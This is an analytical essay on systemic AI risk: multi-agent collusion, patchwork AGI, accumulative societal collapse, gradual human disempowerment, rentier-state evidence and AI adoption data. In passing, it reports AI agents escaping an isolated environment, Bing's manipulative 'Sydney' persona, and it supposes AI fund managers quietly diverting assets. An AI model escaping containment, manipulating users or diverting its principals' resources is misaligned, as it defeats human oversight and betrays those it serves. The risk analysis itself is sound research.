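*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, sorts problems like these into three types of failure and seven factors that help explain them. A group of systems may fail to coordinate, come into conflict, or collude against others. The factors are information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. Emergent agency means that a group behaves as if it had goals or abilities that its members lack.

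Hammond and colleagues use the German petrol stations as an example of collusion. The Flash Crash fits under destabilising dynamics, and the Hugging Face break-in fits under several headings. The headings are useful mainly because they call for different responses. Making agents better at cooperating would help with failures to coordinate, but it could make collusion worse.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask whether a network of limited agents could together amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do. They call such a network a patchwork AGI. In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report. It asks a second agent to find the company's filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them, then writes up the results. The group can produce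 a report that none of its members could produce alone.

Tomašev and colleagues expect businesses to build networks of specialised AI agents because a cheap specialist is often good enough, and because shared communication standards make it easier for agents to find and hire one another. A network could then gain general ability slowly as new agents joined, or suddenly when somebody introduced better software for dividing up the work. People might not recognise this at first, because developers test models one at a time. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups that routinely solve problems no single member could solve, and for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily.

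This is a hypothesis about future networks, as its proponents acknowledge, and it may not hold. If a single model learns to do everything first and becomes cheap enough, businesses will have less need for a patchwork of specialized agents. The Hugging Face agents support part of the idea, because they probably achieved more together than they could have alone. But they were all working on hacking tests, and combining similar agents is different from combining specialists in law, engineering and accounting.

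As a first safeguard, Tomašev and colleagues propose running markets of agents in controlled environments, separated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. People would check the agents' outputs before they affected anything outside. OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated, so isolation can't be the only protection. The proposal also includes safeguards on individual agents, monitoring and regulation. Isolation and human checks also make agents less useful. A company that buys an agent to order supplies needs it to reach real suppliers, and if a person has to check every order, the company loses much of the time it hoped to save.

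## Small harms that add up to a collapse

People repaired the damage done by the trading programs of 2010 and by OpenAI's agents. Kasirzadeh considers damage that many kinds of AI cause at once, faster than people can repair it. According to her accumulative hypothesis, AI causes "a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions" that gradually weaken society's resilience (its ability to absorb a shock and recover) "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She compares the process to climate change, where each emission is minor but the total may do irreversible harm.

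Financial crises may be a closer comparison. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses them as her main example in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025). After decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so shortages did little visible harm and regulators had no reason to tighten the rules. When reserves were low enough everywhere, the system could collapse from a shock it would once have absorbed. The crisis didn't require any bank to intend it or to be powerful enough to cause it alone.

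### The "perfect storm"

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, when AI runs much of daily life. She calls it the perfect storm MISTER, after the initials of the harms involved.

| Harm | Situation in 2040 | Role in the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Personalised propaganda and faked recordings make rational public debate nearly impossible | Divided, distrustful people resist efforts to restore order |
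| Insecurity | Hackers control networks of household devices, and small laboratories can design deadlier pathogens | A cyberattack cuts the power on three continents |
| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves | Adds to the general distrust |
| Economic destabilisation | Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 are gone, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of wealth | Markets crash after the blackouts, and people riot |
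| Rights infringement | Privacy breaches are routine, and AI profiling singles people out unfairly | No separate role |

Some of these harms reinforce themselves. People who have been manipulated once are easier to manipulate again. Governments that increase surveillance meet resistance, and respond with more surveillance. Other harms make different ones worse. Criminals break into smart refrigerators to steal identities, then combine thousands of such devices into networks that can attack a power grid. The blackouts crash markets that automated trading has already made unstable. Small faults in the AI systems used by hospitals and communications networks become serious in the disorder. Every government is busy with problems at home, so nobody organises a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

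The scenario is better at showing how harms could spread than at showing how they weaken society beforehand. Kasirzadeh argues that a fragile society could collapse after a modest disturbance, but the scenario's simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A better example would use a shock that society would survive today, such as a two-day blackout in one country, and explain why it would cause a collapse in 2040. Some parts of the scenario also add little to the explanation, such as the pathogens, which never appear in the final sequence.

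### Collapse without a takeover

This kind of collapse could leave nobody in control. AI systems depend on electricity and spare parts, so they could lose their influence at the same time as governments. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies such a collapse as "gradual loss of control" but illustrates it with a different process, in which AI displaces workers and comes to dominate the economy. In that process, the economy may keep working very well even though people no longer have much say in it.

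Measures that reduce the risk of collapse can increase the risk of AI takeover, and vice versa. Suppose an electricity company gives an AI system authority to detect attacks and reroute power without human approval. The grid may become much harder to bring down, which reduces the risk of collapse, but people have also handed over control of a critical resource. Switching off every AI system at once might end a takeover, but it might also trigger a collapse in a society that depended on those systems. Keeping staff who can run the grid by hand would help reduce both risks.

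The two dangers can also combine, since a society weakened in the way Kasirzadeh describes would presumably be easier to take over. But her hypothesis doesn't require a takeover or superintelligence. Vredenburgh argues that humanity would therefore not be safe just because AI stopped improving, since widespread use of limited systems could still make institutions fragile.

### Harm against repair

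A toy example with invented numbers shows what the hypothesis depends on. Let a society's resilience start at 100. AI harms remove 6 points a year, and repair, such as fixing insecure software or retraining workers, restores 4. A shock causes permanent collapse if it is at least as large as the resilience that remains. After *t* years, resilience is

*R*(*t*) = 100 − (6 − 4)*t*,

so a shock of size 40 becomes fatal after 30 years. In year 10, with resilience at 80, the society would have survived it. More generally, if harms remove *h* points a year and repair restores a smaller number *r*, a shock of size *S* becomes fatal after (100 − *S*)/(*h* − *r*) years.

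| Harm per year | Repair per year | Years until a shock of 40 is fatal | Years until a shock of 10 is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 30 | 45 |
| 6 | 5 | 60 | 90 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 120 | 180 |
| 6 | 6 | Never | Never |

The harm is the same in every row. So even a long list of the damage AI does can't establish the hypothesis without evidence about how much of that damage people repair. Kasirzadeh describes the harms in detail but doesn't estimate how fast they occur or how fast people repair them.

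She does expect repair to get harder as damage accumulates. In the example, repair might restore 4% of the remaining resilience each year, which is 4 points at first and fewer each year after. The shock of 40 would then become fatal after about 20 years instead of 30. But damage can also prompt people to repair more. If they repaired 15% of the accumulated damage each year, repair would start small and grow with the damage. Resilience would level off at 60, because 15% of the 40 lost points is 6, the same as the yearly harm, and the shock of 40 would never be fatal. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out social resistance.

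Harm is ahead of repair at the start of both versions, but only one ends in collapse. Evidence that AI is currently doing damage faster than institutions can fix it would therefore be worrying, but wouldn't be enough to predict the outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that AI capabilities can grow faster than people's means of controlling them for some time while the existing safeguards still have an adequate margin.

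A single resilience score also hides differences between threats. According to *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), resilience is always resilience to a particular threat. A country could become better at stopping cyberattacks while its banks became more fragile, and whether it was more resilient overall would depend on which shock came first.

### Societies have recovered before

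Between 1914 and 1945 Europe went through two world wars, an influenza pandemic and a depression, yet by 1960 Western Europe was richer than ever before. Such recoveries are a good reason to doubt that several crises at once would ruin a civilisation permanently. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier society, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most of those economies and supply chains recovered.

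Her reply is stronger if it is about outside help. Western Europe rebuilt with American money and equipment, and after a worldwide collapse there might be no undamaged country to send any. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that past failures of government could unfold over decades and often stayed local, which let societies muddle through without resolving their conflicts. They expect advanced AI to speed up decisions and tie economic, political and social life more closely together, so that the same failures become sudden and widespread. This is plausible, but they support it with broad historical patterns and don't measure how much AI has reduced societies' ability to muddle through. Close ties can also help countries recover, because a country with a failed harvest can buy food from one with a surplus.

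Even a worldwide collapse might not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people live in many places and conditions, so some would probably adapt. They would need to rebuild only enough for a viable human future, not today's institutions or technologies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says a permanent collapse is possible but extremely unlikely, citing earlier research. Kasirzadeh's scenario stops when recovery is "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse is a real possibility. She doesn't explain what would prevent the survivors from rebuilding over the following centuries.

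The claim that the collapse would be unrecoverable is therefore the least supported part of the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version, about catastrophic rather than existential risk, and her mechanisms fit it much better. A disaster that killed millions of people and took fifty years to repair would still be reason enough to prevent the harms that led to it.

### A threshold that nobody has located

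The hypothesis depends on damage reaching some critical level, but Kasirzadeh doesn't say what that level is. She suggests that historical precedents, expert opinion and continuous monitoring could help set it, and leaves the task to later work. Without a threshold, the hypothesis is hard to test, because whenever society survives a shock, a supporter can say that resilience hadn't fallen far enough yet.

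Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful. She answers that the complexity is an advantage because it reflects how AI really affects society and shows what people should monitor. But a realistic model isn't necessarily predictive. She also proposes computer simulations of how the harms interact. These could rule out some versions of the hypothesis, but they would need the same missing figures for harm and repair, and their results would depend heavily on the values researchers chose.

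Vredenburgh's banking example suggests a way to track fragility without knowing the threshold. Since the financial crisis, central banks have run stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a sudden shock such as a fall in asset prices. Governments could test other critical resources in the same way, for instance by estimating how long food deliveries would continue if the main ordering software failed. Testing one supermarket chain would be much easier than testing a whole society, and Kasirzadeh worries most about the interactions between sectors. Still, repeated tests would show whether particular sectors were becoming more fragile.

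The lack of a threshold also makes regulation harder. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, decision-makers should avoid choices with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh points out that what the principle allows depends on how many choices they consider together. One more AI system for scheduling hospital appointments helps patients and adds almost nothing to the risk of collapse, so the principle allows it. It might not allow ten thousand systems in connected institutions, but nobody decides on all ten thousand at once. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to her in *AI Survival Stories – Responses to Critics* (2025), argue that each deployment also makes later ones more likely and harder to undo, so a careful regulator would count part of that future risk against it. They add that the total risk must at some point exceed the level the principle allows, even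 if it is hard to tell when in practice.

### Is the collapse still a decisive event?

Ord's requirement of a decisive moment is compatible with both Kasirzadeh's scenario and a gradual takeover. In the toy example, the decisive moment would be a large shock, or an earlier loss of the ability to repair, which might go unnoticed. Year 30 isn't decisive, because a society with 40 points left could still save itself by raising repair above harm before the shock arrived.

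The idea of a slow catastrophe isn't new either. Kulveit and colleagues point out that Bostrom described one in 2002 in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or core values over a relatively long time. Kasirzadeh accepts that not everyone who writes about existential risk from AI holds the conventional view. Her hypothesis adds that ordinary harms researchers already study, such as disinformation and insecure devices, could together cause the kind of catastrophe that most earlier writers on AI expected from a superintelligence.

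### Present harms and extinction

This claim about causes is also the basis for Kasirzadeh's hope of reconciling people who focus on AI's existential risks with those who focus on its present harms, two groups who often argue. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had left Google to speak about the technology's dangers, said his concerns were different from those of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on AI's present harms. He said hers were not "existentially serious". If present harms can add up to an existential catastrophe, Hinton's distinction is too sharp. Kasirzadeh calls separating the two kinds of risk "epistemically unsound".

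The two groups could share some projects, since both have reason to want secure power grids and reliable ways to check whether a recording is genuine. Methods developed for one group's concerns can also serve the other's. Kasirzadeh gives the example of interpretability, the study of how AI models reach their outputs, which researchers first used to address social harms and now also use to look for existential dangers. The case for this shared work does not depend on the strong version of her hypothesis, because a severe but recoverable disaster would also justify it.

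The two groups are much less likely to agree on priorities. People who study unfair hiring software mostly object to it because it is unfair to applicants, and they may not welcome being told that their work matters for its effect on the odds of extinction. Some of that work would rank low by that standard, since Kasirzadeh says that not all social harms have existential implications. She also acknowledges that the two groups have different worldviews, including on how much the distant future should count. Her hypothesis doesn't settle that question or answer Hinton's fear of machines more intelligent than people, which would be just as serious in a very resilient society. Kasirzadeh asks researchers to give equal attention to superintelligence and to how social harms compound, but someone who thinks superintelligence is by far the more likely cause of extinction would have little reason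 to agree.

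## Institutions that no longer need people

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with society breaking down. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, gradual disempowerment, society keeps running, perhaps better than before, but people lose their influence over it because it no longer depends on them. Their argument has five premises.

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly every role, from accountant to soldier to friend.
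2. Economies, states and cultures have served people largely because they needed people to function.
3. Companies and governments that keep people in these roles lose out to those that replace them.
4. When people lose influence in one of these domains, they become less able to defend it in the others.
5. Beyond some point, people can't reverse the process.

The most distinctive of these claims is that people influence institutions by being needed. People also influence them deliberately, when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think the less visible influence of being needed may matter more. A company that needs workers has to pay them, whatever its directors think of them, and a government that needs soldiers can't let their families starve. No economy or state has ever managed without people, so nobody has seen what happens when this influence disappears.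 The argument doesn't require institutions to have been fair or kind. Governments have seized property and committed genocide, but even the worst of them needed people, which limited how far they could neglect everyone's basic needs and survive.

People could lose influence to different degrees. In relative disempowerment, they stay well off and may even grow richer, but their share of influence keeps shrinking. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to secure basic needs or freedoms, even if their society is wealthy.

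| Domain | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People prosper, but AI systems make most decisions and command a growing share of resources | People can't afford enough land, energy or food in a booming economy |
| State | Services improve and elections continue, but voters and even ministers have little effect on policy | Nobody can understand the laws, and the state treats people as a nuisance to manage |
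| Culture | Human art flourishes in a niche while machines make most of what people read and watch | Culture means nothing to people, or turns them against their own interests |

Kulveit and colleagues consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss even if nobody's life gets worse, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it had chosen. This is debatable, since patients are better off leaving surgery to surgeons, and a country might be better governed if capable AI systems ran its tax office. The loss is clearer if people later want something different and can't get it.

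### Wages and ownership

When someone buys a coffee, the money pays farmers, drivers and baristas, who spend it on things they want. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and pay for work has stayed at around 60% of the economy for over a century. Most people have money because companies pay for their work, and that money gives companies a reason to make what people want.

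Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. A calculator still needs somebody to decide what to calculate. If AI could make such decisions too, it could also do the new jobs that automation creates, and workers would have no other jobs to move to.

Companies would have good reasons to replace workers with AI even before AI was better at everything. Training an accountant takes years, while copying a program takes only computing power. An employer has to obey minimum-wage and safety laws for a person and pay social security contributions, but has few equivalent obligations for software. And if students expect AI to replace translators soon, fewer may train as translators, so ten years later a publisher may have to use AI because it can't find a translator.

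In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. Machines can make the remaining human work more valuable for a while, until too many workers are competing for too little of it. A period of rising wages therefore wouldn't show that workers were safe.

People can lose their wages and still have an income. Suppose a country's annual income is 100, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of companies, land and machines receive 40. AI then takes over all the work, and income rises to 300. Wages are now zero, but if people still own everything, they receive all 300. A 20% tax on that income would raise 60, enough to replace all the lost wages.

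This is a serious objection to the economic part of the argument. The end of paid work would be disastrous for people who owned nothing and received no share of the tax, but it wouldn't by itself move any wealth from people to machines. If a tenth of the population owned all the capital, power would be extremely concentrated, but people would still be firmly in control.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that owning capital, government redistribution or a universal basic income could keep people prosperous for a time. They cite an essay by Millidge to show that ownership may not be enough to keep power. The essay describes how England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats lost partly because they owned land when the new wealth was in factories, and someone who held shares in every industry would have been better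 protected. The entrepreneurs were also people, so the example shows some people losing to others, whereas humanity as a whole would lose only if wealth or control passed to the AI systems themselves.

### A leak of 1% a year

A very small transfer would be enough if it continued for long enough. Suppose people control all of a society's resources, and their share then shrinks by 1% a year. After *t* years the share is

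*s*(*t*) = 0.99^*t*,

which reaches one half when *t* = ln 2 / −ln 0.99, or after about 69 years.

| Share lost each year | Years until people control half | Years until people control a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,301 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 459 |
| 1% | 69 | 229 |
| 2% | 34 | 114 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 |

People might hardly notice that they were losing relative power during a long boom. If the economy grew by 5% a year, the resources under their control would still grow by almost 4% a year, and after 69 years they would have about fourteen times as much as at the start.

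Land is different because its supply is fixed. If people and AI systems spent the same fraction of their wealth on land, people would end up with half of it, however rich they had otherwise become. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and cite a warning by the economists Korinek and Stiglitz that people might eventually be too weak to defend their property rights. People's shrinking share could therefore turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment, although this would take centuries if the share shrank by 1% a year.

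One possible cause of such a leak is that governments let AI systems, or companies with no human owners, keep what they earn. But as Christiano argued about the production web, competition doesn't determine who receives the profits, so a country that banned AI ownership might lose very little efficiency. AI systems that earned wages might not save much either. If it were cheap to make more of them, they would compete until their pay barely covered their running costs. Governments could also tax whatever was left. Property rights for AI would therefore be more likely to come from sympathy or lobbying than from economic need.

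AI managers could also be unfaithful to their owners. An AI system that ran a pension fund might put 1% of the fund's assets each year into projects that served its own aims or looked good on a faulty measure of success. The pensioners might not object if their savings were still growing. Human fund managers have often charged fees of about this size, but that money stays under human control. AI systems would divert money in this way only if they were at least slightly misaligned.

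Finally, people could give their wealth away. Somebody might leave a house to an AI companion, or come to believe that AI systems deserve resources of their own. But if only some people did this, the transfer would slow over time. Suppose half of all human wealth belongs to people who give away 2% of theirs a year and half to people who give away nothing. Humans would lose 1% of their wealth in the first year, but the second group would keep its half, so the human share would never fall below 50%. Voluntary giving alone would disempower humanity only if nearly everybody gave, or if those who gave could vote to give away other people's property too.

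A tax could also stop the decline. If people lost 1% of their share each year and governments took back 4% of what AI systems held, the human share would level off at 80%. The economic argument therefore depends heavily on whether governments would keep acting for their citizens.

### Taxes, soldiers and consent

Rulers have needed ordinary people to pay taxes, work and serve as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive. A government that wanted a productive workforce and a motivated army had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. South Korea and Taiwan educated their people under authoritarian rule and became democracies about two generations later.

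If most tax revenue came from AI companies, a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens' health and education. Citizens could also find it harder to resist their government. Soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who harms their families risks a coup. Automated forces might obey any order from whoever controlled them, and surveillance software could identify the organisers of a protest before it began. Governments rely on most people obeying the law without being watched, and cheap surveillance would make this voluntary obedience less necessary.

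The law could become less accessible. Ministers might still sign every bill but ask an AI system what to propose, how to write it and what the existing law means. Citizens who wanted to challenge a decision would then need another AI system to explain it.

Governments would have reasons to adopt these systems even if they didn't want more power. AI could make public services cheaper and reduce petty corruption, and a country that kept a mostly human army might fall behind its rivals. Some of these changes would be improvements. For example, almost everyone who uses a court would benefit if it decided cases in a day instead of two years.

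The need for taxes also affects the plan to replace wages with public money. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably willing to pay. If it instead pays them an income out of AI profits, they depend on the government, which can threaten to stop the payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people solve an economic problem by relying more on a state that is under similar pressure. Giving every citizen permanent shares would reduce the danger, since the government wouldn't have to renew the payment each year. It could still confiscate the shares, but only openly.

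### The evidence from oil-rich states

Some governments already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it relies largely on payments from abroad, usually for oil. At times more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya has come from oil. If governments are responsive because they need their citizens, rentier states should be less democratic than similar countries without oil.

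Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He controlled for each country's income, Muslim population, earlier level of democracy, and membership in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He estimated that relying on oil exports as much as Nigeria or Kuwait did lowered a country's democracy score by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings less money directly to the state.

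The evidence about taxes in particular is weaker. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, as the theory predicts. But when Ross included taxes in the calculation, the estimated effect of oil fell by only 17%. This was a crude test, but it suggests that oil affects democracy mostly in other ways, perhaps by paying for patronage or security forces. Ross also quotes John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist who found that heavy taxes in the region had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

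Oil countries may also differ from others in ways that are hard to measure, such as their colonial history. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing each country only with itself at other times. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) relies mainly on this kind of comparison, using data going back to 1800, and found no evidence that oil or mineral wealth prevents democracy.

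Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that most of those two centuries are little help in judging oil's effect on democracy. No country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918, and foreign companies took most of the profits until the 1970s. Governments then nationalised the industry or negotiated better contracts. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost exactly the same rate between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. The result held when they compared each country with itself over time.

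This history fits the idea that governments respond to those they depend on for money. Oil seems to have affected politics once the government itself received the money. But if AI companies could move their profits abroad, a government might still need its citizens' taxes, or it might have to please the companies.

If dependence on citizens makes governments more democratic, losing oil revenue should do so too. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, a working paper by Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), covers 36 countries whose production had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the general trend among these countries, and by about 13 points among those that peaked after 1980. Government revenue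 fell and protests for democracy increased, as the theory predicts. Andersen and colleagues are cautious about calling oil's decline the cause, because other events may have happened at the same time. Ross worked on both of these later studies, so they aren't fully independent checks of his original finding.

Researchers still disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, say the field is perhaps further from consensus than it was a decade or more earlier. *New evidence on the oil democracy nexus* covers 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and finds that whether oil appears to harm democracy depends on which other factors the analysis includes. *Avoiding the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson, 2023) presents Timor-Leste, one of the world's most oil-dependent countries, as an exception that escaped the expected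 harm to democracy. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll argue that Guyana's recent oil boom hasn't fundamentally transformed its politics either.

There is more support for the narrower claim that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Ross was arguing this by 2015, in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*. *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, by Schmoll and Swenson, also finds substantial evidence for it, but no consensus that a general curse exists. An autocrat who doesn't need taxes can apparently hold on to power more easily. This is weaker evidence that an established democracy would stop being one if AI funded its government. Norway has plenty of oil and is still a democracy. Ross's model also predicted smaller effects in richer countries. In a country of 20 million people, it predicted that a discovery worth $10 billion a year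 would lower the democracy score by 0.93 points if average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

Oil-rich states are only a partial test of what AI could do, because their rulers still need people as soldiers, police officers and civil servants. AI could replace those people too, so its effect might be stronger. However, oil money has mostly strengthened human rulers. Kuwait's government may need its citizens less than Denmark's does, but Kuwaitis run it. Oil-rich states are therefore much better evidence that ordinary citizens could lose influence than that everybody could. There is a separate dispute about whether rulers could also lose control, even if their AI systems did what they were told.

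### Making and spreading culture

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, culture includes beliefs and customs as well as art. These compete, and the ones people copy survive. A useful recipe spreads because it helps those who learn it. Harmful beliefs can spread too, but a belief that ruins a community tends to disappear when that community loses out to others. Until now, every custom and ideology has needed enough living people to carry it on.

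AI could weaken this limit, because machines can write, recommend and repeat ideas without suffering the consequences. An ideology hostile to people could survive among AI systems even if its human followers died out. AI could also test millions of variations of a conspiracy theory and find the most persuasive ones before people learned to recognise them. Much of the pressure to adopt AI here would come from things people like. For example, an AI companion can listen with unlimited patience at three in the morning, when many people have no friend who would.

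Human culture could do well in absolute terms and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools and can reach more people than before, but their cultures are marginal in the countries where they live.

In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a volatile, manipulative character called Sydney, a small example of a cultural pattern that seems to suit machines. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about Sydney, and those texts ended up in the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave similarly. But people still determined whether Sydney survived. It spread because they found it fascinating, and AI companies now usually modify their public models to prevent it.

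One objection is that even if machines make nearly all films, songs and news, people will decide which ones succeed as long as they have most of the money. Works promoting an ideology of human extinction would have trouble finding human customers. People can also learn from one another. If those who spend every evening with a flattering chatbot visibly do badly, others may copy their happier neighbours instead.

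Consumer demand does constrain institutions, but only loosely. Many of the students who used TikTok in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment would have paid for everyone to quit, so people can keep a product popular even when they would rather nobody used it. Demand would also protect people less if AI systems did much of the choosing. Writers already adapt to the algorithms that rank their posts, and if AI assistants selected and summarised most of what was published, writers would have to write for the assistants first. The objection also depends on people still having most of the money. If wealth gradually shifted to AI systems, human taste would matter less each year.

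### From money to law to public opinion

When the economy, the state or culture fails people, the other two can protect them. Voters can elect a government that taxes automated companies, for example, and a newspaper can expose a minister who takes bribes from them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that damage can also spread from one of the three to the others, because a company can buy political influence whether or not the result is good for people.

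Suppose a law requires a human banker to approve every large business loan. Banks that let AI systems do all the preparation grow faster and earn more than the others. They spend some of the money on lobbying, and the government drops the requirement because it fears that business will move abroad. Fully automated banks can now lend within minutes, so the remaining human bankers lose their customers. The banks advertise the new system as faster and less biased, which may be true, and sponsor programmes that make the old one look absurd. After twenty years, most voters have never met a human banker. A politician who wants to restore human approval finds little public support and hardly anyone qualified to do the job. The banks, now richer, begin lobbying for AI systems to sit on their boards.

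As in the production web, AI could take over in this story without anyone wanting it to. But as long as the automated banks have human shareholders who can remove the software, the loop makes those shareholders more powerful. It disempowers everyone only if the shareholders eventually lose control too.

Governments and the public can also resist an industry's influence. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence both. Doctors, courts and voters eventually turned against it, and American adults are now less than a third as likely to smoke as they were in 1965. A supporter of the argument could answer that governments had a financial interest in healthy workers, and that the doctors and lawyers earned a living independently of the tobacco companies. If AI removed both conditions, a similar campaign might be harder to win.

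The claim that people couldn't reverse the process has the least direct evidence. The countries whose oil ran down suggest that citizens can regain influence when a government needs them again. But AI revenue wouldn't run out like an oil field, and a government with automated police could ignore protests that an oil state had to take seriously. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that people would gradually hand over control to AI and die out as a result. Like his earlier estimates, this is a personal judgment that depends partly on whether people would notice the danger and act together while governments and companies still needed them.

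## How much work and decision-making AI has taken over

Companies and governments still depended on people in 2026, though they were giving AI more of the work. Surveys usually measure this by counting who has adopted AI, so a florist who asks a chatbot for a slogan counts the same as a bank that lets software grant loans. Adoption figures can group together four different situations, and an office that pays suppliers' invoices could be in any of them.

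| Situation | In the office | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI | A clerk asks AI to check an invoice | Surveys of firms and workers |
| Depending on it | The office misses its deadlines when the AI is down | What happens during an outage |
| Letting it decide | AI pays invoices that nobody has looked at | The share of payments made without human approval |
| Being unable to take the decision back | The clerks have left, and the office can't afford to replace them | An attempt to do the work without AI |

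Only the last two bear directly on a takeover. A company can use AI in every department, and depend on it as much as on electricity, while its managers still make all the decisions. Even if AI makes some of them, the company keeps control as long as it could return those decisions to people without more expense or disruption than it could bear. It therefore helps to ask whether each figure would be different if AI had simply become a popular tool.

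### Use and dependence

The most reliable figures on American firms come from a nationally representative survey that the government runs every two weeks. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, as described by TechInformed, puts the share at just over 21% for the second quarter. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so weighting firms by their number of employees raises the share, from 18% to 32% in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

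Other surveys give much higher numbers. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports that 78% of American firms used some form of AI, based on a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries published by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The wording of the question can make a large difference. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", but since November 2025 it has asked about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used AI only to write job advertisements could honestly have answered no in October and yes in December, so comparing figures from before and after the change would exaggerate the growth in adoption.

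Much of this use is shallow. The executives in the four-country survey spent an average of an hour and a half a week using AI, and 28% didn't use it at all. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses and found that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to the Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). These figures don't show that AI is more than a tool, since nearly every firm also uses email without being taken over by it.

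There is less evidence about dependence. In a 2026 survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, 78% of small businesses that used AI said limiting their access to it would slow their growth, and 75% said it would hurt their profits, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*. The Chamber lobbies for business and has an interest in that answer. Businesses would also say this about other useful tools, such as a plumber's van. Data on how these firms coped with a week-long outage would be more informative.

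Companies may also become dependent on AI as a side effect of saving money. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people. About a third said their organisations had decided not to buy a piece of software because AI coding agents could build it in-house. Those organisations now depend less on software suppliers, but if their staff don't understand the code, they will need AI to maintain it.

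### Letting AI decide

Figures on AI agents come closer to measuring delegation. McKinsey defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps on their own. Among respondents from companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their company had moved beyond experiments and pilots to scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

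These percentages count any company that is scaling agents in at least one part of its business. Tinkoff and colleagues found that no more than 12% of respondents reported scaled agents in any single business function, such as IT or marketing. The main exception was software engineering at technology companies, at 31%. The Decoder reports a similar pattern in Anthropic's data on its customers, where software engineering accounted for close to half of agents' actions. The McKinsey figures also don't show how often agents need a person's approval before they act.

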